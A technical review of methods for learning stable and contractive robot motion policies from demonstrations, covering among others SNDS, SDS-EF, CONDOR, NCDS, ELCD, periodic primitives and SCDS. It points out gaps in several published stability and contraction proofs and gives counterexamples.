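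In "chaining", the robot instead follows a sequence of policies, switching from one to the next. This lets it cross its own path or move directly away from the goal, neither of which a single LPV-DS policy can do. The stability theorem assumes that all the policies have bounded velocities, that every switch happens within a finite time, and that the last policy is globally asymptotically stable. These assumptions guarantee that the robot reaches the goal, but not that it stays near the goal when it starts nearby, because a robot that starts a millimetre away may still run through the whole chain. The theorem therefore does not establish global asymptotic stability, despite its name.

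### Polynomial policies and Lyapunov functions

Abyaneh and Lin's method, PLYDS (polynomial dynamical systems), replaces the mixture with polynomials. Let b(x) be a vector containing 1 and the powers of each coordinate up to some degree. Each component of the policy has the form bᵀP_i b, and the Lyapunov function V has the form bᵀQb with a shorter b. If Q ⪰ 0, then V is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. The derivative V' is also a polynomial, so matching coefficients gives a matrix G with V' = bᵀGb for a longer b. Abyaneh and Lin claim to prove global asymptotic stability if Q ⪰ 0 and G ≺ 0.

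A solver can check such matrix conditions without sampling states. It minimises the squared velocity error on the demonstrations, plus a penalty on large coefficients, subject to these conditions. G contains products of the policy's coefficients and those of V, so fitting both together is again a non-convex problem. The search can also miss valid Lyapunov functions, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares.

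No policy that stops at the goal can satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly. Since b contains the constant 1, it is never zero, so G ≺ 0 makes V' negative everywhere, including at the goal. But the velocity is zero at the goal, so V' must be zero there. A correct version would require both V − ε‖x‖² and −V' − ε‖x‖² to be sums of squares for some small ε > 0.

In practice, the solver accepts small violations, with a tolerance that Abyaneh and Lin vary between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹. These violations matter most far from the goal. With the usual settings, a policy of degree six and a V of degree two, bᵀGb can contain terms up to the eighth power. G should have no positive eigenvalues, but if it has one of 10⁻⁴, the bound on V' at a coordinate value of 10 is about 10⁴ instead of zero. Abyaneh and Lin report that complex policies can become unstable when the tolerance or the penalty is badly chosen.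 They pushed a physical Kinova arm away from its path and it recovered, but this tested only a few states.

A Lyapunov function V of degree two excludes the same motions as LPV-DS. Higher degrees allow more shapes but require more computation. PLYDS also uses a separate Lyapunov function for each dimension, and all of them must decrease. If they all decrease, so does their sum, which could serve as a single Lyapunov function. Using separate functions is therefore no less restrictive, although Abyaneh and Lin say it is. They saw better accuracy on some motions, probably because the optimisation is easier.

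### Correcting a neural network's output

Manek and Kolter proposed a correction in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (2019) that works with almost any network. Let f̂ be an unrestricted network and V a Lyapunov function that a second network represents. The policy is

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x)·max(0, ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + c·V(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²,

where c is a positive constant. If f̂ already makes V fall at the relative rate c, the formula leaves it alone. Otherwise it subtracts the smallest vector that achieves this rate. Taking the product of f with ∇V gives V' ≤ −c·V at every state, so the guarantee holds by construction and ordinary gradient descent can train both networks. Besides meeting the usual conditions on a Lyapunov function, V must have a gradient that vanishes only at the goal.

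Abyaneh, Sosa Guzmán and Lin (2024), in *Globally Stable Neural Imitation Policies*, use this idea in SNDS (Stable Neural Dynamical Systems), a stable baseline in many later comparisons. They consider exponential stability too restrictive and drop the term c·V. Their Lyapunov function is

V(x) = v̂(x) − v̂(0) + δ‖x‖²,

where v̂ is an input-convex network and δ is small. Such a network has non-negative weights between its hidden layers and convex, non-decreasing activation functions, so its output is a convex function of x.

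The SNDS proposition that the policy is globally asymptotically stable for any two networks with bounded weights is false as stated, for two reasons.

Without the term c·V, the correction only ensures V' ≤ 0. If f̂ equals ∇V, for example, the formula subtracts all of it, and the robot stands still wherever it starts. Restoring c·V with a very small c would fix this and hardly restrict the motion, since c only sets a minimum speed of convergence.

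The minimum of V can also lie away from the goal. In one dimension, suppose v̂ approximates (x − 1)² and δ = 0.01. Then V = 1.01x² − 2x, and the robot may come to rest at its minimum, near x = 0.99. Replacing v̂(x) − v̂(0) with zero wherever it is negative would keep V convex and put its only minimum at the goal.

A practical adjustment weakens the proof further. The denominator ‖∇V‖² is tiny near the goal, so the SNDS paper recommends adding a small number ε to it and smoothing the maximum. This makes the correction slightly too small, so where r = ∇V·f̂ is large and positive, V rises at a rate of about r·ε/(‖∇V‖² + ε). The plotted policies do converge, and these problems with the proof don't show that a trained SNDS policy will fail, but the evidence for convergence comes from the plots rather than the proposition.

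Even with a sound proof, a convex V excludes some motions. For any state p on a demonstration, V must be lower at all later states. A convex function that is below V(p) at several points is also below it everywhere between them, so p cannot lie between later states or, more generally, in their convex hull. The shelf motion fails this test because the gripper starts on the line between the goal and the place it backs away to. Abyaneh and colleagues acknowledge that convexity is not essential and suggest using invertible transformations to avoid it.

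Corrections can also make a motion jerky where they switch on. In *Stable Motion Primitives via Imitation and Contrastive Learning*, Pérez-Dattari and Kober (2023) saw abrupt transitions in CLF-DM, an older method that corrects a Gaussian mixture policy with a learned Lyapunov function.

### Straightening the motion with an invertible network

Rana, Li and colleagues took the route through diffeomorphisms in *Euclideanizing Flows* (2020), whose method later papers call SDS-EF. An invertible network φ maps each robot state x to a latent state y = φ(x), with φ(0) = 0. In the latent space, the motion is as simple as possible: y' = −y, a straight line to the goal. By the chain rule, the robot's own policy must then be

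f(x) = −J(x)⁻¹·φ(x),

where J is the Jacobian of φ. Training bends the straight lines until they match the demonstrations.

The function V(x) = ‖φ(x)‖² proves stability, since V' = −2V everywhere. The proof needs φ to be a diffeomorphism onto the whole space, which coupling layers guarantee by construction. Each layer leaves half the coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a positive scale factor for the other half, so it can be inverted by subtracting the shift and dividing by the scale factor. The policy is also contractive on bounded regions, but training does not limit the overshoot constant, which may be very large.

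This method works for the shelf example because the level sets of V are bent spheres, which need not be convex, and a diffeomorphism can straighten any smooth path that does not cross itself. No policy of the form x' = f(x) can follow a path that crosses itself, because the robot would need two velocities at the crossing. Adding velocity to the state solves this, since the robot passes through the crossing with a different velocity each time.

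Another limit is that no continuous policy x' = f(x) can reach a target orientation from every start. For example, the states of a joint that can turn all the way round form a circle. Near a stable goal, the policy turns the joint clockwise on one side and anticlockwise on the other. Because the velocity is continuous, it must be zero somewhere else on the circle, and a joint that starts there never moves. Orientations in three dimensions have the same problem.

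Published comparisons disagree about whether SDS-EF is stable. Abyaneh and Lin plot SDS-EF streamlines that do not reliably reach the goal, and the SNDS paper reports instability on some motions, mostly far from the demonstrations. Pérez-Dattari and Kober treat the method as stable but found erratic motions with speeds of up to 382 mm/s, compared with a peak of around 40 mm/s in the demonstrations. A nearly singular J could explain both observations, because its large inverse produces large velocities, and numerical integration with fixed steps can then overshoot even though the exact solution converges. Abyaneh and Lin also left out the original code's preprocessing, which included smoothing and subsampling, as did Pérez-Dattari and Kober.

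Pérez-Dattari and Kober point out that SDS-EF rollouts may leave the robot's workspace on their way to the goal. The proof does not rule this out, because V measures distance in the latent space.

### Encouraging stability with a loss

Pérez-Dattari and Kober's own method, CONDOR, does not require an invertible network. It treats a hidden layer of an ordinary network as the latent state y = ψ(x) and compares it with a simple latent system that converges to y* = ψ(0). By their theorem, the policy is globally asymptotically stable on the workspace if, at every state, the latent image of each rollout follows the simple system and only the goal maps to y*. Together, these conditions make ψ a diffeomorphism, so CONDOR aims for the same structure as SDS-EF but does not build it into the network.

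Training starts short rollouts at random states and minimises the imitation error plus a multiple of

‖y_t − z_t‖² + max(0, m − ‖y_t − y_{t−1}‖)²,

where y_t is the latent image of the rollout and z_t is the state of the simple system. The term with the margin m keeps successive latent states apart, so that the robot does not stall away from the goal. CONDOR also clips any step that would leave the workspace, and this part of its safety does hold by construction.

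The theorem is correct, but training does not guarantee that its conditions hold at every state, even when the loss is low. The loss cannot reach zero near the goal, because the simple system's steps become shorter than m as it converges, and the matching term then conflicts with the margin term.

Pérez-Dattari and Kober tested CONDOR's convergence to the goal instead of proving it. For each of the 30 LASA motions, they ran the policy for 2,000 steps from 1,225 starts and counted a run as successful if it ended within 1 mm of the goal. Every CONDOR run succeeded, while more than a third of a behaviour-cloned network's runs failed. A version of CONDOR whose latent system had fixed gains failed in fewer than 0.01% of runs.

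Success from all 1,225 starts is strong evidence in two dimensions. If the starts were independent random draws, it would imply with 95% confidence that at most about 0.24% of the workspace leads to failure for a given motion. Such evidence is much harder to obtain in higher dimensions, because 1,225 starts form a 35 by 35 grid, and the same spacing in six dimensions would require about 1.8 billion starts. For a six-joint table-cleaning motion, Pérez-Dattari and Kober plotted 100 simulated rollouts, all of which reached the goal.

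### Flow matching with a Lyapunov constraint

The policies so far give one velocity per state, so they average demonstrations that move differently from the same state. *Let the Dynamics Flow* (Pérez-Dattari, Leiva et al., 2026) combines stability with flow matching, a generative method related to diffusion. For a robot state x, flow matching starts from a random vector h and moves it along a learned field u from τ = 0 to τ = 1. The final h is the robot's velocity, and different random vectors can lead to different motions.

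The Lyapunov function is V(x) = ‖ψ(x) − ψ(0)‖², where ψ is a trained network. Any velocity that decreases V (∇V·x' < 0) is acceptable. These velocities fill half of the velocity space, so the robot can have several good actions to choose from, whereas SDS-EF forces the latent state to move straight towards the goal.

The soft version of the method penalises violations at sampled states and, like CONDOR, gives no guarantee at other states. The hard version corrects u the way Manek and Kolter correct f̂. This correction makes the distance D between h and the acceptable half-space shrink at a rate of at least λ. For a proof, ψ should be invertible, so that V is zero only at the goal and ∇V is nonzero everywhere else.

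Even then, the finished velocity can lie slightly outside the half-space, because shrinking D at rate λ until τ = 1 guarantees only that D(1) ≤ e^(−λ)·D(0). With λ = 5, a random vector that starts 3 units outside the half-space may end 0.02 units outside it. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues move the boundary of the half-space inwards by a margin, which must be larger than this remaining distance. But Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no fixed margin covers every draw. A fixed margin would also prevent the robot from slowing to a stop at the goal. Applying the correction once more, to the finished velocity, would remove the remaining distance.

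In experiments, the method matched or outperformed existing methods on data with a single way of doing each task, and did much better than them on data with several ways. It was also applied to a humanoid robot and to a simulated chemical system with 1,682 state variables.

### Attraction to the demonstrated path

All these proofs concern the goal and not the route to it. Li, Darwiche and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry-Aware Policy Imitation*, build a policy that returns to the demonstrated path instead. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of a demonstration, and let v(x) be the expert's velocity at that point. The policy is

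f(x) = λ₁·v(x) − λ₂·∇d(x).

The v term moves the robot along the path, and the ∇d term pulls it towards the path. If the nearest point is not an end of the demonstration, the line from x to that point meets the path at a right angle. The v term then does not change d to first order, so d falls at exactly the rate λ₂. If λ₂ is constant at 5 cm/s, a robot that starts 10 cm from the path reaches it in two seconds.

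This proves that the robot converges to the path. The robot also reaches the goal if the demonstration keeps moving until it stops there. The argument extends to states whose nearest point is an end of the path. At the beginning, the expert's velocity cannot increase d, since otherwise a later point would be nearer, and at the end that velocity is zero. The proof fails at states that are equally far from two parts of the path, where the nearest point jumps from one part to the other.

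Li and colleagues usually blend the policies of several nearby demonstrations, but their proof does not cover the blend. If two demonstrations pass an obstacle on opposite sides, the attractions can cancel halfway between them, and the robot may head straight for the obstacle. The proof also does not cover objects that the robot pushes, and they leave the stability of the robot together with its surroundings to future work.

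The method still performs well on such tasks. On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, it scored 85.8 against 82.3 for a diffusion policy. It needed no training when the input was the block's pose. On the Robomimic tasks, it matched the diffusion policy on Lift and did slightly better on Can (0.96 against 0.94) but worse on Square (0.82 against 0.87).

Bakker, Böhmer and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Cooperative Mobile Manipulation using Learned Dynamical Systems*, compare the two kinds of attraction in simulations of two mobile robots working together. CDSM policies return to a demonstrated curve, while PUMA, a successor of CONDOR, heads for the goal. With noise in the measured state, PUMA's success rate fell in all three tasks, from 96–100% to 82–87%. CDSM stayed at 98% in two tasks but dropped from 91% to 79% in the third, where the robots collided more often. Bakker and colleagues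 attribute PUMA's losses partly to its attraction to the goal instead of the demonstrated region, and partly to its slower simulation, which left less time for replanning, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

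## How can all trajectories of a learned policy be made to converge on one another?

Contraction restricts how the velocities f(x) change with the state x. SEDS and LPV-DS do not guarantee it because their Lyapunov proofs restrict only the velocities themselves. Researchers first added contraction as a constraint on training and later tried to build it into the network.

### Constraints on Gaussian mixtures and kernels

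Ravichandar, Salehi and Dani (2017) introduced contracting dynamical system primitives (CDSP) in *Learning Partially Contracting Dynamical Systems from Demonstrations*. They fit a Gaussian mixture policy under constraints from partial contraction analysis, which compares each rollout with one particular solution, here the robot at rest at the goal. They therefore state a guarantee that every rollout converges to the goal. This guarantee does not bound the gap between two moving rollouts in terms of their initial gap.

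In the same year, Blocher, Saveriano and Lee proposed C-GMR, which also starts from a Gaussian mixture but adds a stabilising control input to it. *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting contraction as local.

Sindhwani, Tu and Khansari (2018), in *Learning Contracting Vector Fields For Stable Imitation Learning*, build the policy (CVF) from matrix-valued kernels and can place its equilibria exactly at chosen points. A kernel policy is a weighted sum of fixed functions, so its Jacobian is linear in the weights. The Jacobian test at any chosen state is then a convex constraint on the weights, and a solver can find the best fit that satisfies it. But a solver can handle only finitely many such constraints, and Jaffe and colleagues point out that CVF imposes them around the data and may not contract elsewhere.

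How far the contraction extends from a demonstration depends on how quickly the Jacobian changes. Suppose the symmetric part of the Jacobian has no eigenvalue above −γ anywhere on the demonstration, and the Jacobian changes by at most H‖x − y‖ between states x and y. All these eigenvalues then stay negative within a distance γ/H of the demonstration. With γ = 1 per second and H = 0.1 per second per centimetre, this region is a tube with a radius of 10 cm. If one rollout follows the demonstration exactly, any other rollout that starts less than 10 cm from it converges to it, because the gap can only shrink. This guarantee does not cover a robot pushed 20 cm away. *Teleoperator Imitation with Continuous-time Safety* (2019) aims for such a contracting region around the demonstrations.

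Contraction can also be checked over a whole region after training. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* trains a controller and a metric together, then bounds the contraction condition over a box of states. The check needs 2ⁿ matrix tests for n state variables, or 1,024 for the paper's ten-state quadrotor. Training for the quadrotor took less than ten minutes. The controller does not learn from demonstrations, but the same kind of check could in principle certify a motion policy on a bounded workspace.

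### Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems

Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues wanted a policy that needs no constraints during training. In their method, NCDS, a network takes the state x and outputs a square matrix N(x), from which the method forms

K(x) = −(N(x)ᵀN(x) + εI),

where ε is a small positive constant. NᵀN has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of K is at most −ε, whatever the network's weights. K is supposed to be the Jacobian of the policy. To get a velocity, NCDS integrates K along the straight line from a reference state x₀ to x. With h = x − x₀,

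f(x) = v₀ + ∫₀¹ K(x₀ + s·h)·h ds.

The reference state can be learned or set to the mean of the training data, but the velocity v₀ at that state is always learned. Training uses ordinary gradient descent to minimise the squared velocity error on the demonstrations. A numerical solver has to evaluate the integral for every velocity, which slows the policy down.

Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues call NCDS the first neural network architecture "guaranteed to be contractive for all parameter values". The guarantee holds in one dimension because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the derivative of the integral is K.

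### The integral does not always recover the Jacobian

In two or more dimensions, the claim fails. Differentiating the integral gives

∂f_i/∂x_k = K_ik(x) + ∫₀¹ s·Σ_j (∂K_ij/∂x_k − ∂K_ik/∂x_j)·h_j ds,

where the derivatives of K are those at x₀ + s·h. The extra term vanishes everywhere if ∂K_ij/∂x_k = ∂K_ik/∂x_j for all i, j and k, which means that each row of K is the gradient of some scalar function. This condition is also necessary, since every row of a Jacobian is a gradient. A network with arbitrary weights does not satisfy it.

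For example, take N(x) = diag(√3·x₂, 0), ε = 1, x₀ = 0 and v₀ = 0. Then K = −diag(1 + 3x₂², 1). Its first row is not a gradient, because the first entry varies with x₂ but the second does not vary with x₁. Along the line from the origin, 3x₂² becomes 3s²x₂², which integrates to x₂². The policy is therefore

f(x) = (−x₁(1 + x₂²), −x₂).

At the state (2, 1), K is −diag(4, 1), but the true Jacobian has rows (−2, −4) and (0, −1). The Jacobian's symmetric part has rows (−2, −2) and (−2, −1), with eigenvalues of about 0.56 and −3.56. The positive eigenvalue means some neighbouring rollouts initially move apart.

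A tiny gap at (2, 1) grows by at most about 3.5%, but the growth has no limit as the starting point moves further out. The exact solution of the equations shows that if one rollout starts at (x₁, 1) and another starts a tiny distance away in the x₂ direction, the gap in x₁ reaches about 0.28·x₁ times the initial gap, or about 28 times from (100, 1). No single overshoot constant covers the whole plane, so no uniformly bounded metric can make this policy globally contractive. A steeper network causes the same problem closer to the goal. With 10√3·x₂ in place of √3·x₂, a tiny gap in x₂ at (1, 0.1) grows to about 2.9 times its initial size.

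If v₀ = 0, all trajectories still converge exponentially to x₀, whatever the weights. The integral then has the form f(x) = B(x)·h, where B(x) is the average of K along the line. Averaging symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are all at most −ε gives another such matrix, so B(x) is one too. Half the squared distance to x₀ therefore changes at the rate hᵀB(x)h ≤ −ε‖h‖², and the distance falls at least as fast as e^(−εt).

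But NCDS learns v₀, and a nonzero v₀ can remove even the single goal. Let N(x) = diag(√3·x₂, √3·x₁), ε = 1, x₀ = 0 and v₀ = (2.5, 2.5). The policy is

f(x) = (2.5 − x₁(1 + x₂²), 2.5 − x₂(1 + x₁²)),

and its velocity is zero at both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). Both equilibria are stable, so two robots with the same policy can come to rest in different places and never converge. All that remains for arbitrary weights is that rollouts eventually come within about ‖v₀‖/ε of x₀, which is a loose bound when ε is small.

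### What the literature says about this condition

Lorraine and Hossain (2019) proposed integrating a learned Jacobian in *JacNet*. They note that with more than one input, the learned field need not be a gradient, so the integral may depend on the path. They left this problem to future work, and their experiments have only one input, where it cannot arise.

In *Input Convex Gradient Networks*, Richter-Powell, Lorraine and Amos (2021) studied integrals of matrices of the form VᵀV, where V is a network's Jacobian, and derived the exact condition under which the integral has VᵀV as its Jacobian. They found that a single layer satisfies this condition but not every network does, and they state that convexity is no longer guaranteed when the condition fails. According to *Gradient Networks* (2024), nobody had yet identified a deeper network that satisfies it.

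The main text of the original NCDS paper applies the theorem for line integrals without mentioning this condition. *Extended Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2024) adds that the result does not depend on the path, citing Lorraine and Hossain, but it never states the condition, so it does not repair the proof.

The single-layer case does suggest a valid policy:

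f(x) = v₀ − ε·x − Wᵀg(Wx + b),

where W and b are trainable and g applies a smooth, non-decreasing function to each coordinate. The Jacobian is −εI − WᵀDW, where D is diagonal with non-negative entries, so the policy contracts at rate ε with no overshoot and needs no integral. Subtracting the gradient of a deeper input-convex network also works. Either way, the Jacobian is symmetric and the distance to the goal must always fall. The robot can neither spiral into the goal nor back away from it, which rules out the shelf motion that SEDS could not learn.

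Jaffe and colleagues criticise NCDS for this restriction because they assume that its policy has the symmetric Jacobian K. The policy (−x₁(1 + x₂²), −x₂) shows that the Jacobian need not be K. Because the integral condition fails, NCDS is more flexible than they suggest, but it loses its guarantee.

In the extended paper, NCDS with a symmetric K learned the linear system whose matrix has rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1), but it cannot match that system everywhere. The averaging argument above gives h·(f(x) − v₀) ≤ −ε‖h‖² for every NCDS policy, while for the linear system, whose Jacobian is not symmetric, the left side equals 2 when h = (1, 1). The fit must therefore fail in some directions from x₀, though the demonstrations may avoid them.

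### Experiments with NCDS

Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues tested contraction by starting five rollouts close together on planar LASA motions and plotting their average distance over time. The distance fell steadily only for NCDS. Their conclusion that the other methods are not contractive doesn't follow, because a contractive policy with α > 1 can let rollouts separate before they converge. The steady decrease for NCDS is encouraging, but the test covered only a few neighbouring starts.

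Jaffe and colleagues plotted NCDS policies at different stages of training and found some with several equilibria and others with diverging rollouts. They attribute both problems to the lower-dimensional latent space that NCDS uses for high-dimensional motions. The example with two stable equilibria shows that the integral alone can cause multiple equilibria.

The extended paper also tries to strengthen the contraction by replacing ε with one learned constant per dimension and adding a loss term that rewards differences between these constants. With this change, rollouts from a grid of starts reached the region around the demonstrations 276% faster, according to a count of the time steps they spent inside it. This count doesn't measure how quickly rollouts converge on one another, and Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues caution against crediting the improvement directly to the new loss term. The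 constants may be as small as 10⁻¹⁰. If time is in seconds, a gap shrinking at that rate would take about 317 years to fall to 37% of its original size. Even a valid proof would therefore guarantee only very slow convergence unless training kept the constants well above their minimum.

Another variant adds a skew-symmetric matrix to K, which should allow rotation. It did worse than the symmetric version on two LASA motions. Its rollouts took detours outside the data, and its average contraction rate on the "Angle" motion was 0.006, compared with 0.034 for the symmetric version. If these rates come from K and not from derivatives of f, they do not measure the policy's contraction.

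### Latent spaces with fewer dimensions

NCDS becomes unreliable in high dimensions when data are scarce, so Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues first compress the robot's state x with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network maps x to a few latent variables z, and its decoder network μ maps z back to a robot state. The decoder appends zeros to z until it has as many coordinates as x, then applies a series of invertible transformations. This makes μ injective, so different latent states give different robot states. NCDS computes the latent velocity z', and the decoder's Jacobian Dμ converts it to the robot's velocity, x' = Dμ(z)·z'.

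If the latent policy is contractive, this construction guarantees contraction only on the surface of robot states that the decoder can produce. Suppose the decoder maps a two-dimensional latent space onto a flat tabletop, and the encoder ignores height. A gripper 2 cm above the table then receives a velocity parallel to the table and stays 2 cm above it, so two rollouts that start at different heights never converge.

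In the extended paper, a correction first moves such a state back to the surface. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that this movement may not be contractive, but argue that it lasts only a finite time. The proof would be simpler if the policy kept the discarded coordinates e and made them decay as e' = −k·e alongside the latent motion, because the whole latent system would then be contractive whenever the policy for z is.

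NCDS needs a further restriction to handle orientation. It represents a rotation by a vector whose length is the angle, and its decoder produces only angles below 180 degrees. This keeps the decoder injective, but near 180 degrees two almost identical orientations can have vectors that point in opposite directions. The guarantee therefore cannot cover all orientations.

NCDS compressed the 44 joint coordinates of a simulated human into a two-dimensional latent space and learned a tennis forehand from a single demonstration.

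### Extended Linearized Contracting Dynamics

Jaffe and colleagues avoid the integral in their method, ELCD. By the mean value theorem, every smooth policy with an equilibrium at x* has the form f(x) = A(x)·(x − x*), where A(x) can be the average Jacobian along the line from x* to x. ELCD uses networks to produce A directly:

A(x) = −P(x)ᵀP(x) − cI + Q(x) − Q(x)ᵀ.

P and Q are unrestricted network outputs, and c is a positive constant. The sum of the first two terms is symmetric, with eigenvalues of at most −c. The last term, Q − Qᵀ, is skew-symmetric (its transpose is its negative), so hᵀ(Q − Qᵀ)h = 0 for every h. This term can turn the motion around the goal but does not change the distance to the goal. The goal can be fixed in advance or learned, and it is an equilibrium from the first step of training.

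The proof of stability uses a virtual system. Take any rollout x(t) and treat A(x(t)) as a known function of time. Now consider a second variable y that obeys

y' = A(x(t))·(y − x*).

The Jacobian of this system with respect to y is A(x(t)), because A does not depend on y. By the Jacobian test, any two solutions y approach each other at rate c. One solution is y = x*, which is constant, and another is y = x(t), the original rollout. The rollout's distance to the goal is therefore at most e^(−ct) times its starting distance.

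This argument does not compare two moving rollouts, since each has its own virtual system. The Jacobian of f is A plus the derivative of A multiplied by x − x*, and this second term can grow with the distance from the goal. For example, the policy (−x₁(1 + x₂²), −x₂) is an ELCD policy with P = diag(x₂, 0), Q = 0 and c = 1. It converges to the goal at rate 1, but no single overshoot constant bounds the gap between every pair of rollouts. This contradicts the abstract's claim that ELCD is globally contracting, because the paper's definition requires uniform bounds on the metric. Bounding the network outputs does not solve the problem, because the gap can still grow in proportion to x₁ when a bounded function of x₂ replaces x₂².

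If A does not depend on the state it multiplies, the derivative term disappears and the condition on A then proves contraction with α = 1. *Statistical Learning of Contractive Dynamical Representations for Composite Adaptive Control* (2026) uses a similar sum of symmetric and skew-symmetric matrices in a model that predicts disturbances. Its skew-symmetric part is half the difference between a matrix and its transpose, which works in any dimension, whereas the skew version of NCDS is written only for three dimensions.

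### The converse theorem and its constants

To get from stability to contraction, Jaffe and colleagues use the converse theorem of Giesl, Hafstein and Mehrabinezhad. In its simplest form, the theorem defines the metric M through the total future size of a tiny displacement δ:

δᵀM(x)δ = ∫₀^∞ ‖δ(τ)‖² dτ,

where δ(τ) is what the displacement becomes after time τ. The integral is finite because all displacements eventually shrink exponentially near the goal. As the rollout advances, less of the future remains, so the left side falls at the rate ‖δ‖². If the eigenvalues of M lie between a and b, this gives a contraction rate of at least 1/(2b) and an overshoot constant of at most √(b/a).

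Such bounds exist on any closed ball around the goal. ELCD rollouts that start in the ball never leave it, because their distance to the goal always decreases, so ELCD is contractive on every bounded region. But b can grow with the ball's radius. For the policy (−x₁(1 + x₂²), −x₂), it grows roughly as the square of the radius, so this proof gives a slower contraction rate and a larger overshoot constant for a larger workspace.

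The theorem applies to any smooth policy with a globally exponentially stable goal, as long as rollouts start in a bounded region. Calling a policy "contractive" on a real workspace therefore adds little to calling it exponentially stable without a value for α, which ELCD training neither calculates nor limits. SCDS is based on recurrent equilibrium networks, which instead satisfy a condition on the difference between any two rollouts.

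### The role of the diffeomorphism

Like SEDS, ELCD without a change of coordinates requires the robot to approach its goal at every moment. Jaffe and colleagues demonstrated this with trajectories that first move away from the goal, taken from the linear system whose matrix has rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1). Plain ELCD pulled the rollouts towards the goal too early, but ELCD with a learned linear change of coordinates matched the data.

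For more complicated motions, ELCD uses an invertible network to map the robot's state to a latent space with the same number of dimensions. Unlike the NCDS decoder, which reaches only the states on a surface, this map covers every state, so the convergence guarantee holds across the whole state space. Contraction on bounded regions also carries over from the latent space to the state space.

Jaffe and colleagues train the map and the policy together. NCDS trains its autoencoder first, with a loss that does not account for whether a contractive policy could follow the latent trajectories. When Jaffe and colleagues implemented this two-step training, it did not fit the data reasonably well, so they also trained NCDS jointly for their comparisons. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues obtained good fits with two steps, which suggests that the failure depends on the data or the implementation.

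SDS-EF also uses a diffeomorphism, but its latent policy is always y' = −y. The Jacobian at the goal is then −I in any coordinates, so the robot cannot oscillate as it settles. ELCD's skew-symmetric part allows such oscillations, and Jaffe and colleagues say this part is why ELCD fits simulated pendulums accurately.

### Several tasks and camera images

Each policy so far represents a single motion. The extended paper introduces Conditional NCDS, which adds a task variable w to the network's input so that one network can represent a family of policies. In one planar test, w selected between two shapes, and in another it specified the target.

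The task variable w can also come from a camera. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues placed a soft object at three positions on a table and passed a photograph through ResNet18, a pretrained image network. A small trainable layer reduced the network's 1,000 output features to the three numbers used as w. One model learned to grasp the object and another to drop it, each from seven demonstrations. The robot succeeded in the runs shown, but these used the same three positions and did not test the policy on new ones.

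Any guarantee assumes a fixed w, and Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues say it is uncertain how the policy responds if w changes during a motion. If every policy in the family contracts in ordinary distance without overshoot, two rollouts that receive the same sequence of tasks keep converging through every change. With overshoot, each change can multiply the bound on their gap by α. The rollouts still converge if the changes are separated by a time T that satisfies α·e^(−γT) < 1, or T > ln(α)/γ. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5 per second, the task should change at most once every 2.8 seconds.

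### Periodic motions

A contractive policy x' = f(x) has a single equilibrium, so it cannot keep repeating a motion such as wiping a table. Two robots at different points of the same cycle would have to converge, but they can't if both keep moving around it. Periodic tasks need a weaker property, transverse contraction, in which rollouts converge to a common cycle but may remain at different phases.

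Stölzle, Rusch and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Move in Rhythm*, achieve this with Orbitally Stable Motion Primitives (OSMPs). An invertible network maps the robot's state to a latent space, where two coordinates follow a Hopf oscillator. In its standard form, the oscillator has the radius r and the angle θ obey

r' = κr(1 − r²/R²), θ' = ω,

with κ, R and ω positive. The radius approaches R from either side while the angle keeps increasing. Training bends this circle into the demonstrated cycle, and a network can vary ω to reproduce changes in speed.

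Stölzle and colleagues prove transverse contraction from every state except the centre of the cycle, r = 0, provided the policy does not rescale its velocity in the robot's own coordinates. The variable u = 1/r² obeys u' = −2κ(u − 1/R²), so differences in u shrink at the rate 2κ everywhere except at the centre, where u is infinite. A robot that starts very close to the centre may take arbitrarily long to reach the cycle. As with the global claims for NCDS and ELCD, no single overshoot constant holds for every starting state.

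Transverse contraction does not align phases, so robots that must move in step need a separate mechanism to synchronize them, which Stölzle and colleagues add. They also condition the invertible network on the task. Their policy for a turtle robot was trained on only a forward and a reverse swimming gait, and it changed smoothly from one to the other.

In tests on physical robots, a UR5 arm wiped a whiteboard, and a KUKA arm continued sweeping with a broom after people disturbed it. A soft robot called Helix followed its contours less accurately and visibly oscillated. Stölzle and colleagues attribute these errors to the low-level controller, mainly its inverse kinematics, rather than to the learned policy.

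## How does a policy built on recurrent equilibrium networks stay contractive?

SCDS is the method that Abyaneh and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. From a starting state x₀, the policy plans a trajectory in four steps:

1. Run a trained invertible network g backwards to get u₀ = g⁻¹(x₀), which has as many coordinates as x₀.
2. Convert u₀ into a latent state z(0) = P⁺u₀. P is a trained matrix with one row per robot coordinate and one column per latent coordinate, and P⁺ is its pseudoinverse.
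3. Let the latent state follow z' = f(z), where f is a continuous-time recurrent equilibrium network (REN).
4. Convert each latent state into a planned robot state, x(t) = g(P·z(t)).

The latent space usually has 32 to 64 dimensions, even for planar motions. The planned velocity therefore depends on latent coordinates that are not determined by the robot's position, and a planned path can cross itself, which is impossible for a policy of the form x' = f(x). Because of the extra coordinates, the designer must also choose when to re-encode the robot's state after a push.

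### Why the latent system contracts

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, introduced RENs for discrete time. Martinelli, Galimberti and colleagues (2023), in *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, developed the continuous-time version that SCDS uses. Without external inputs or constant offsets, its equations are

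z' = A·z + B·w, v = C·z + D·w, w = σ(v).

The vectors v and w hold the inputs and outputs of the neurons, and σ applies an activation function such as tanh to each entry. In the general model, w appears on both sides of w = σ(C·z + D·w), so a computer has to solve this equation for w. The solution is the "equilibrium" in the name. Martinelli and colleagues avoid this step by requiring D to have zeros on and above its diagonal. The first neuron then depends only on z, the second on z and the first neuron, and so on, so the computer can evaluate them in order.

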